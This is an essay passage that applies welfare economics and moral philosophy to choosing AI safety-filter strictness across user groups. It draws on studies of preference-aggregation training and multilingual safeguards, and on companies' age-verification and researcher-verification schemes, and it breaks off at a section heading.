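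Moving to a larger model did little for the worst-served languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each system scored hateful messages above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The larger Qwen3Guard averaged 0.81 over nine languages, and the smaller one 0.65. Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and Hindi stayed at 0.54. Under plain maximin, the upgrade would count as no improvement because the lowest score, Hindi's, didn't change. That is hard to accept when the average rose so much and no language's score fell.

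These tests don't measure how often the guard models block ordinary users' messages. The test messages are deliberately confusing, and developers designed the models to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells a rival approach to detection, though the shuffling method doesn't depend on those ties.

### Training for the worst-off group

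Some researchers apply maximin during training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of annotators its own reward model and train the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here π is the chatbot, $r_u(x,y)$ is group u's reward for reply y to request x, and the last term penalises moving far from the original model. If the developer doesn't know the groups, an algorithm finds them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models and repeating. At each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

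The paper motivates this with an impossibility result for ordinary RLHF. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns a weighted average of the groups' preferences. Compared with a chatbot trained for group u alone, the group's loss is at least

$$c\,\delta_u\,(1-\eta_u),$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\delta_u$ measures how unusual its preferences are, and c is a positive constant that depends on the training set-up. (The steps of the published proof appear to give the square of $\delta_u(1-\eta_u)$, a weaker bound that varies in the same direction.) Distinctive preferences matter more than small numbers here, since cutting a group's share from 20% to 1% raises $1-\eta_u$ only from 0.80 to 0.99. "Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result. Any single chatbot must compromise between groups that want different replies, including one trained with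 maximin.

In the first experiment, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF made the small model GPT-2 write positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF made it write positive, short ones.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. When both groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each group would prefer the trained chatbot's replies to the original model's. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the results were:

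| Training | First group's win rate | Second group's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the unbalanced version by 12 points for the second group, with no visible loss for the first. But its reward models apparently came from data with equal numbers in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and it shows an advantage of about 4 points. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts, too few to establish a difference that small with any confidence.

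The method also has a conceptual problem because maximin requires reward levels that are comparable across groups, and pairwise choices don't provide them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, choices depend only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the predicted choices, but it could stop that group from having the lowest reward. How engineers scale the reward models therefore partly determines which group the method treats as worst off.

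Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by training directly on the choices. They give each group a weight that grows as the model's errors in predicting that group's choices accumulate. This reduced errors for the worst-predicted groups in data on global opinions. It also changes what "worst off" means, because a group whose members disagree with each other may be hard to predict even if the chatbot serves them well. Ramesh and colleagues concede that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and reduce average performance.

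Small groups are a further difficulty. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly if it supplied less than about 20% of the data, because its reward model had too few examples to learn from. Their alternative learns features of good replies from everyone's data and uses each group's own data only to decide how much each feature matters. The table gives the minority's average score for two tasks with simulated preferences:

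| Minority's share of data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |

Sharing data helps most when the minority is small, as biologists are in the invented example. MaxMin-RLHF did better in maths with minorities of 15% and 20%. Maximin training with perfect knowledge of the groups' preferences would have scored 0.808 for film reviews and about 0.41 for maths, well above both methods' scores.

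Other recent work moves away from strict maximin. *APPA* (2026) criticises earlier methods for updating the chatbot on behalf of one group at a time, and gives every group an adjustable weight. This criticism fits MaxMin-RLHF better than the method of Ramesh and colleagues, which already gives every group a weight. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested one small model on one opinion survey and found that adaptive weights gave the most equal results, with competitive scores for the worst-off group.

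According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some links between such methods and social choice theory are not yet settled practice. The experiments described here concern style, reasoning and opinions, so they don't show how well the methods would work for refusals.

### A guaranteed floor

An operator can protect badly served groups without letting them decide everything by maximising the sum subject to a floor, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did. With the original three groups, this rule picks A for floors up to 0.20, B for floors above 0.20 and up to 0.60, and C for floors above 0.60 and up to 0.75. It never picks E over C, because a gain of 0.001 above the floor counts no more for biologists than for anyone else. This answers Harsanyi's main objection unless the operator sets the floor at the highest achievable level.

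Rawls called this compromise restricted utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he found it much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. Once a floor rules out intolerable results, the third condition for using maximin no longer holds. Rawls objected that the worst-off may still lose so that others can prosper, which could leave them resentful and withdrawn from public life. He also expected endless disputes about how high to set the floor. The first objection is weaker for chatbot users than for citizens, who can't easily switch to another society. The second applies just as much to chatbots, especially when a company that benefits from a low floor sets it.

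One way to set the floor is to tie it to what the median user gets. The encyclopedia gives the example of a minimum income of one third of the median. Under A, the median user is at 0.96, so the floor would be 0.32 and A would fail. B would pass and be chosen. But an operator could also meet such a floor by serving the median user worse.

Sampling error also affects floors. In the test of twenty equally served groups, an 85% floor would wrongly fail at least one group 56% of the time. A score of 84 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 76% to 90%, so the operator should collect more data before changing a setting based on that score.

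The choice of groups still matters. If virologists count as a separate group, no setting in the example meets a floor above 0.20. The operator could then minimise the total shortfall below the floor. With a floor of 0.50, the shortfall is 15 useful answers per 1,000 requests under A, 3 under B, 3.5 under C and 4 under D. B has the smallest shortfall, but it still leaves virologists at 0.20.

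## How should the people whom safety measures protect be counted?

Settings A to D all carried the same expected harm, so the people whom misuse would hurt did not affect the choice. In practice, loosening a safeguard usually adds some harm. An operator can cap expected harm and maximise helpfulness within that limit, give harm a weight and subtract it from helpfulness, or include potential victims as another group in the welfare function. These methods can lead to different settings even when everyone agrees on the facts.

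### A ceiling or a price

With a price, the operator picks the setting that has the highest value of

$$h^{*}-\lambda H,$$

where H is expected harm and λ is the price of one unit of harm, measured in helpfulness. The term h* is the score from the operator's aggregation rule: the average for the utilitarian sum, the equally distributed equivalent for a prioritarian rule, and the lowest level for maximin.

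Suppose the operator in the invented example now has to choose between a strict and a loose setting:

| Setting | General users (80%) | Second-language users (15%) | Biologists (5%) | Average | Equivalent at ε = 1 | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.30 |
| Loose | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.894 | 0.890 | 0.60 |
| Gain | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.30 |

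The operator counts the added harm as 0.045, meaning it is as bad as every user losing 4.5 useful answers in 100. Loosening raises the average by less than this, so the utilitarian sum favors the strict setting. Loosening raises both the equivalent at ε = 1 and the lowest level by more than this, so the rules that use those measures favor the loose setting. The prioritarian rule switches from strict to loose when ε is a little above 0.5.

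A ceiling on harm removes this disagreement. Every group is better off under the loose setting, so all three rules choose it if its harm is below the ceiling. The remaining disagreement is over how high to set the ceiling. Any ceiling also implies a weight on harm relative to helpfulness, just as a classifier's threshold implies a value for the loss from a harmful answer.

A ceiling on harm and a sum that deducts harm from helpfulness can respond differently when circumstances change. If retraining the classifier halves the harm that loosening adds, the deduction for that harm drops to 0.0225 and the sum favors the loose setting. With a ceiling, the improvement matters only if it brings the loose setting under the limit. If legitimate users double while the number of attackers stays the same, the harm per user halves and the sum again favors the loose setting, but a ceiling on total harm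 gives the same answer as before.

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared caps and prices for pollution, assuming that the regulator doesn't know the exact cost of cutting it. A cap does better when each further unit of pollution does much more damage than the last, because allowing too much is then the more harmful mistake. Spam does damage roughly in proportion to its volume, which favours a price. A weapon that requires only one successful request fits neither case well, since most of the damage comes with the first failure, and a cap would help only if it were close to zero.

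### Putting the victims in the function

A price treats harm as a lump and ignores who suffers it. For every 1,000 users, a price of 0.045 stands for a loss of 45 units. That loss could consist of 450 people each losing 0.10 or 75 people each losing 0.60. If these people are in the welfare function alongside the users, the difference matters:

| Harm from loosening, per 1,000 users | Utilitarian sum | Prioritarian, ε = 1 | Maximin |
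|---|---|---|---|
| Priced at 0.045, outside the function | Strict | Loose | Loose |
| 450 people fall from 0.90 to 0.80 | Strict | Loose | Loose |
| 75 people fall from 0.80 to 0.20 | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| 50 people fall from 0.80 to 0.20 | Loose | Strict | Strict |

The last row reverses the results in the first. Fifty victims lose 30 units in total, less than the 38.5 that users gain, so the sum favours the looser setting. The other two rules now favour the stricter one because the victims end up worse off than the biologists. Inequality aversion can therefore favour either setting, depending on who is worst off among the people the operator has chosen to count.

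Helpfulness can't be measured for victims who never asked the system anything, so counting them requires measuring everyone's well-being instead. That makes comparisons between people harder. It also changes who is worst off. If the scale measures how well whole lives go, maximin would almost always give priority to victims of grave misuse, however few they were and however much help everyone else lost.

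Strict settings can also hurt people who never use the system. If a filter delays research on antivenom, some of the harm falls on snakebite patients. An operator that counts outsiders only when they are victims of misuse will choose a setting that is too strict.

### Many small losses against one grave one

In the priced example, general users gain only 0.02 extra answers each, but they are so numerous that they account for 16 of the 38.5 extra answers per 1,000 users. Some philosophers think gains this small shouldn't count at all against a grave harm.

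The best-known case comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and his injury would not get worse if he waited until the match ended. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) quotes the passage in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, written during that year's tournament, and doubts that most people would agree.

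Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) explains the natural reading, on which the person with the largest individual complaint has the most reason to reject a principle. Each viewer's complaint is small, and nobody has their combined complaint. This differs from maximin, which considers how badly off people are rather than how much they stand to lose.

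Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian philosopher, defends full aggregation and accepts that enough headaches can be worse than a death. He argues that most of us already live by this view, since few people think it wrong to keep a higher speed limit that saves millions of drivers a little time, even though a lower one would save lives. He also argues that a death seems less bad than some number of slightly lesser injuries, which together seem less bad than a larger number of still lesser ones, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is false or deny that "worse than" is transitive.

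*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a position between these two, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. This view adds up people's claims, but only those that are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can. Utilitarians and prioritarians think enough of either would outweigh the death, while under maximin no number of either would.

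Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for when a weaker claim is relevant against a stronger one. The weaker claim is relevant if its owner could permissibly put it before a stranger's stronger claim. You may use your own resources to save yourself from paraplegia even if a stranger dies as a result, but not to avoid a headache. By this test, a request for a holiday itinerary is irrelevant when a stranger's life is at stake, but a patient's question about whether two drugs are dangerous together may well be relevant.

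Voorhoeve also reports an online survey in which 63.9% of 532 respondents gave the answers that fit his view, while 4.1% thought that the number of people could be decisive in both cases. Most respondents were philosophy students or readers of a philosophy mailing list, and he suspects that people already interested in the question were overrepresented. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what users of an AI system would think.

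Limited aggregation can change the operator's choice. In the case with 50 victims, each victim loses 0.60. If a gain of 0.30 is relevant to that loss but gains of 0.02 and 0.05 are not, only the biologists' 15 units count against the victims' 30. The operator then stays strict, even though loosening has the higher utilitarian sum. The operator would loosen only if there were fewer than 25 victims per 1,000 users. Voorhoeve also gives more weight to the claims of people who would otherwise be badly off, but this helps the victims at least as much as the biologists.

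Critics of limited aggregation object that its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available, which Arrow's fourth condition was meant to rule out. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that the view also faces a "fatal dilemma", which Hart summarises and rejects in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. On some versions of the view, adding claims to both sides can make the losing group win, even if the claims added to its side are fewer and weaker. On other versions, two groups that each lose to a rival group can win when they are combined and compared with their rivals combined. An operator using one of these other versions might keep two filters strict when it considered them separately but loosen both when it considered them together. Hart thinks that limited aggregation survives the dilemma, but a company using it would at least need a rule about which decisions to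 take together.

### Prospects or outcomes

Jones is certainly in pain, whereas misuse might never happen. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by how people fare in the outcome (ex post). Steuwer explores the difference with three cases from Michael Otsuka. In each, the government must stop a deadly pathogen, and one way of doing it costs a man in Florida, Bob Johnson, a leg. The alternative puts 40 million Californians at risk:

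- **Dust:** a dust cloud will kill exactly one Californian, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can identify in time.
- **Wheel:** a giant roulette wheel picks one Californian at random to die.
- **Guns:** each Californian faces a separate gun with a 1-in-40-million chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do.

As far as anyone can tell, each Californian's risk is the same in all three cases, and no larger than many risks people take when crossing a road or swimming in the sea. If only those prospects count, Bob's complaint about losing his leg outweighs any Californian's complaint. That seems wrong in Dust, and Steuwer agrees. One particular Californian is already certain to die if the cloud comes, and that person's complaint is no weaker because we don't know who it is. In Wheel, no particular Californian is already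 certain to die, so Steuwer would accept the risk to California. Otsuka would still sacrifice the leg, because somebody would die in Wheel too.

The Guns case is difficult for people who judge by outcomes, because there may be no victim. Some of them say that a victim's complaint counts in full only if a death is certain. Steuwer objects that a tiny chance that the wheel kills nobody would then change the verdict in Wheel. He thinks the better version discounts the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the 37% chance that nobody is harmed.

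These choices matter a great deal for catastrophic misuse. Suppose a looser biology filter adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million of the world's eight billion people. The same risk then has three descriptions:

- By prospects, each person's chance of dying rises by 1 in 80 million. Any biologist who goes from 0.30 to 0.60 has more at stake than that.
- By outcomes with a discount, the worst-off person has a complaint against death at one ten-thousandth of its full strength.
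- By full aggregation, the expected toll is 100 deaths.

(Steuwer's own view would also depend on whether an attacker has already settled on a target, since people living there would face a higher risk than everyone else. A company could hardly find that out.)

Judging by prospects is too permissive for this kind of decision. Spreading the same expected deaths over more people makes each person's complaint smaller, so the approach is most lenient towards harms that threaten everybody. Repetition makes this worse, because a hundred such decisions would add up to about 10,000 expected deaths without raising anyone's risk by more than 1 in 800,000. Many of the people at risk would also get little in return. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so most people are exposed to the risks of a product they don't use.

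Full aggregation avoids this problem, but it lets enough trivial conveniences outweigh the 100 deaths. Limited aggregation combined with expected deaths would avoid both problems, if its supporters can say when a small chance of a grave harm counts as grave.

### When the probability is in dispute

All these approaches need an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, unless the operator ignores probability, and disagreement about that estimate can matter far more than disagreement about fairness. In the priced example, the three rules disagree only when the price is between 0.039 and 0.30, a range of less than a factor of eight. If experts' estimates of the probability differ by a factor of 1,000, the price could run from 0.0014 to 1.4, with 0.045 in the middle on a logarithmic scale. Every rule loosens at the low end, and none does at the high end, where the price exceeds the whole range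 of helpfulness.

Averaging the estimates gives a lot of influence to whichever expert names the highest number, so it doesn't treat the experts as equals in any useful sense. If one says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million, the average is about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the first expert. A utilitarian can defend this, because the larger risk would dominate the expected toll if that expert were right.

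A ceiling on expected harm requires the same disputed probability. An operator can instead cap something it can measure, such as the share of dangerous test requests that the model answers. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at the launch of Claude Fable 5 worked roughly like this (for its reasons, see "Can different users be given different operating points?"). The choice of limit still depends on the disputed judgment but doesn't make it explicit, so the operator should say what probability and damage would justify the limit.

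### Users whom a looser setting hurts

Some of the people whom safeguards protect are users. In the example, loosening raises the average for general users from 0.90 to 0.92, but some of them could still be worse off. Suppose one in ten is a minor, and levels measure the benefit of answers minus any harm they do to the person asking. If minors fall from 0.90 to 0.50 and adults rise to 0.967, the group's average is still 0.92. The sum doesn't change, and maximin still favors loosening because biologists were at 0.30. But loosening now raises the equivalent at ε = 1 by only 0.041, less than the 0.045 needed to justify it, so the prioritarian rule favors staying strict.

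Companies try to avoid this trade-off by identifying minors. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses signals such as the account's age and when its owner is active, and ChatGPT defaults to the safer experience when the prediction is uncertain. Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that appear to belong to someone under 18 in a stricter mode, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Even users who gave an adult's date of birth can be placed in this mode. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the system "is not perfect" and says adults can leave the stricter mode by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona.

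The utilitarian formula for blocking requests also works for choosing the operating point of age prediction. If the adult mode harms a minor nine times as much as the teen mode harms an adult, the system should apply the teen mode to any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. At that threshold, nine out of ten accounts belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults who got stuck in teen mode. Such complaints are expected with a cautious system, so they don't prove that the threshold is wrong. Giving adults an easy way to prove their age reduces the harm to them and justifies an even lower threshold, but it helps less for adults who have no suitable document or don't want to share their face.

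ChatGPT also treats some minors as adults. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen mode launched. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode in many days of testing, even when the testers said they were 13. In teen mode, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed to refer users to crisis services in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. A stricter refusal threshold wouldn't fix that, because a teenager in crisis needs a good answer rather than a refusal. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no influence over its results.

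Anthropic allows only adults to use its own consumer services, according to its *Child safety guidance for developers*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that the company deactivates the accounts of users it suspects are under 18. Excluding minors protects them from harmful answers by Claude but also deprives them of useful ones, and usage statistics won't record that loss.

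Legislators are starting to limit these choices. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, which probably includes some general-purpose ones. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), *Adam's Law*, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so they can't treat users of unknown age as adults. Most of these duties start in July 2027. A new New York law requires companies to block "harmful features" for under-18s, including chatbots that pretend to be a friend, according to Yanes (2026), *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*.

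### Unequal protection by language

Safeguards can also protect speakers of some languages less well than others. Government institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and people checked the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but they don't reveal which model was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. The exception was privacy, where English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and about 14% below it for the other. The results come from a single run per language, so small differences mean little.

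*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that models are often least safe in English. The researchers collected 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations, each a commercial model at a particular randomness setting. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61, including all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Failure to understand the prompt explained only 2.2% of the replies that the researchers checked for this, so it doesn't by itself explain why the Grok models were safer in other languages.

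Zhang and colleagues also separated a language's overall effect on safety from gaps specific to particular prompts. The prompt-specific gap was larger than the overall effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Bad translation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, though it caused some extreme cases. For example, a prompt about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it.

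Both studies measure answers to test prompts, not harm to people. About 14% of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used were harmless or mostly harmless, so some of the "unsafe" answers may have been fine. Among the rest, advice on self-harm may hurt the person who asked, while help with fraud hurts other people, often speakers of the same language. Where a filter both misses more harm and wrongly blocks more legitimate requests, as one did in Hindi and Thai (see "Which users lose the most when a model is made more cautious?"), the same community can get less help with legitimate requests and also suffer more of the harm that the filter misses.

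An operator therefore can't assume that safeguards need tightening in every language except English. With Grok, that policy would give Bengali speakers fewer useful answers and leave the weaker English safeguards unchanged.

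## Can different users be given different operating points?

In the invented example, all three groups have shared one setting, so more help for biologists has meant less for another group. Suppose the operator could recognise every biologist and relax the biology filter for them alone. It could then run setting A, which puts general users at 0.96 and second-language users at 0.90, while the relaxed filter raises biologists from 0.20 to 0.90. If none of the biologists is an attacker, expected harm doesn't rise. Every group does better than under B, C or D, so this arrangement is best under the utilitarian sum, the prioritarian rule and maximin.

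No operator can recognise every biologist, and the people it misses bring the conflict back.

### Tagging

The economist George Akerlof analysed the same idea for welfare payments in 1978 and called it tagging. A government that can't observe need directly can give more to people with a visible trait that goes with need, such as old age or blindness. Suppose it guarantees everyone a share m of average income and spends a further share k on other things. A flat tax then has to take

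$$t=m+k .$$

If only a tagged share q of the population gets the guarantee, the tax falls to

$$t=qm+k .$$

With m = 0.40, k = 0.15 and q = 0.10, that is 19% instead of 55%, so the same budget can support the tagged people much more generously.

In an AI system, the equivalent of the tax is extra misuse. Loosening a biology filter for everyone helps every attacker who asks, but loosening it only for verified biologists limits that help to attackers who get verified.

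Akerlof also listed the drawbacks of tagging: some needy people lack the tag, other people have a reason to acquire it, and somebody has to run the checks. A good tag is therefore hard to fake. Language would be a poor tag, because if an operator loosened its filter for Hindi, where false refusals are common, an attacker could write in Hindi.

Verification changes the odds both inside and outside the scheme. Let o be the odds that a certain kind of request comes from an attacker, s the share of honest researchers who get verified, and a the share of attackers who do. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the odds become

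$$o\,\frac{a}{s}\ \text{ among verified users},\qquad o\,\frac{1-a}{1-s}\ \text{ among the rest}.$$

Suppose one in 1,000 people asking a detailed virology question is an attacker, and under the threshold formula the system should block the question when that risk exceeds one in 10,000. Without verification, the system blocks everyone. If 60% of honest researchers and 3% of attackers get verified, the risk among verified users is about one in 20,000, and the system can answer them. Among unverified users, the risk rises to about one in 400 because most honest researchers have left that group, so those who remain look more suspicious than before.

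Low take-up also makes a scheme fragile. In this example, the risk is too high unless an attacker's chance of getting verified is less than a tenth of an honest researcher's. The scheme must therefore admit fewer than 6% of attackers if 60% of honest researchers are in it, and fewer than 0.6% if only 6% are.

Checking credentials won't stop every attacker. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory mailed the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would presumably have passed any check on his profession.

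### The people without a tag

Suppose 60% of the biologists in the invented example get verified and reach 0.90 regardless of the public setting. The other 40%, who are 2% of all users, get the public setting. Suppose also that too few attackers pass the checks to change expected harm.

| Public setting, with verification | General users (80%) | Second-language users (15%) | Verified biologists (3%) | Other biologists (2%) | Average | Equivalent at ε = 1 | Equivalent at ε = 2 |
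|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.934** | **0.920** | 0.882 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.904 | 0.902 | **0.900** |
| C | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.833 |

Adding verification to any one setting makes some people better off and nobody worse off, but it can also change which setting the operator prefers. At ε = 1, it changes the best setting from B to A, because once most biologists are verified, the remaining 2% carry too little weight to justify a looser public filter. A biologist who fails to get verified therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.20 when verification is introduced.

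The switch doesn't happen if ε is above about 1.6, and maximin still picks C. An operator with a lower ε could avoid the switch by choosing the public setting as though verification didn't exist, then adding the scheme. That would keep B and leave nobody worse off than before, but average helpfulness would be 0.03 lower than with A.

### How Anthropic released Fable 5

Before Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its June 9, 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it feared that well-resourced attackers would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

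One of its examples concerns adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its models for the task, but the strongest ones beat specialised protein models. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

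When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Not all scientists were persuaded. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who paraphrased the company's message as "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

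After the August 7 update, the classifier let through far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and more clinical questions from health professionals. But Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, describes the update's headline figure, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks, as a drop in false alarms on "elementary biology and medical questions". On that description, the figure doesn't show how much fallbacks fell for researchers, who may have seen almost no change. It also doesn't cover all fallbacks, because the filters for cyberattacks and for copying the model's abilities trigger them too.

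### What the rules imply about the launch and the update

The launch of Fable 5 gave people outside biology a better model, and biologists could keep using Opus 4.8 for their biology work. Some API users got refusals instead of fallback answers, but they could call Opus 4.8 directly. If nobody was worse off and the added risk of misuse was acceptable, launching Fable 5 ranks above holding it back under every rule, except that plain maximin ranks the two equally if the worst-served biologists gained nothing.

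That argument leaves out competition among drug companies and laboratories. A computational chemist may lose ground to a rival who can use a much better model for everything except chemistry. An operator that counts competitive position as part of a user's welfare can't treat the launch as harmless to the users it left out.

A second alternative was to launch with a narrower biology filter. This would have helped biologists without making the model less helpful to other users, but it would have raised the risk to the public. As in the earlier example with a penalty for harm, such a risk is easiest to justify under maximin and hardest under the utilitarian sum, though counting potential victims in the welfare function can reverse this order.

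The August update raises a question about what to fix first. Imagine that an operator has time for only one of two projects before its next release:

- **Everyday questions:** the 10% of users who sometimes ask about health or school biology rise from 0.85 to 0.95.
- **Research access:** the 1% who are professional biologists rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

Improving everyday questions adds 0.010 to the average and improving research access adds 0.006, so everyday questions rank higher under the utilitarian sum. Research access ranks higher under the prioritarian rule at ε = 1 and under maximin, where improving everyday questions counts for nothing because the worst-served group stays at 0.20. Real projects also differ in risk. A clearer rule about lab results would help an attacker very little, while research access could help one a great deal, so an operator that follows any of these rules might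 start with everyday questions.

### Two names for one model

Anthropic also responded by releasing the same model under two names. This practice grew out of Project Glasswing, which had given a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April 2026. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

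| Release | Public version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5, with broad filters | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity filters |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, with narrower filters | Mythos 5.1, for a set of US organisations |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2, with filters for biology and cybersecurity | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations in two verification programs |

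The first plan for biology was to remove the biology and chemistry filters for a small number of researchers and leave the cybersecurity filters in place. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which followed, is more cautious. It gives verified life-science professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with biology safeguards that are loosened but not removed, so these users get a different operating point from the public.

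The program started slowly. In June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. In late August, it said it had enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, but didn't say how many. In early September, the program was still invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. By November, researchers could apply.

Security teams have a separate Cyber Verification Program. At first it offered only Anthropic's weaker Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, but it now includes Mythos 5.2. Users outside the program can now have Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to interrupt Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's had. Requests for penetration testing, in which a defender attacks a system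 with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model unless the user is verified.

OpenAI has similar schemes. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it offered vetted life-science institutions a less restricted version if their work needed it and their biosafety and security controls were good enough. That version still blocked help with weapons. OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for security work. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in that program and then applying for Anthropic's, which he considers similar.

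The paired releases also show how much the public filters lower scores on a given test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. A 0.7-point difference across a mix of sciences is compatible with very large losses in biology, as was Fable 5's low average fallback rate.

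A verified user may gain more from looser filters than from the strongest model. In Anthropic's tests of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. At least for this task, an operator worried about giving outsiders its best model could offer them most of the benefit by relaxing the filters on a weaker one. But the weaker model would be almost as useful to an impostor, so the operator would have to verify users nearly as strictly as it would for its best model.

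### Who is left out

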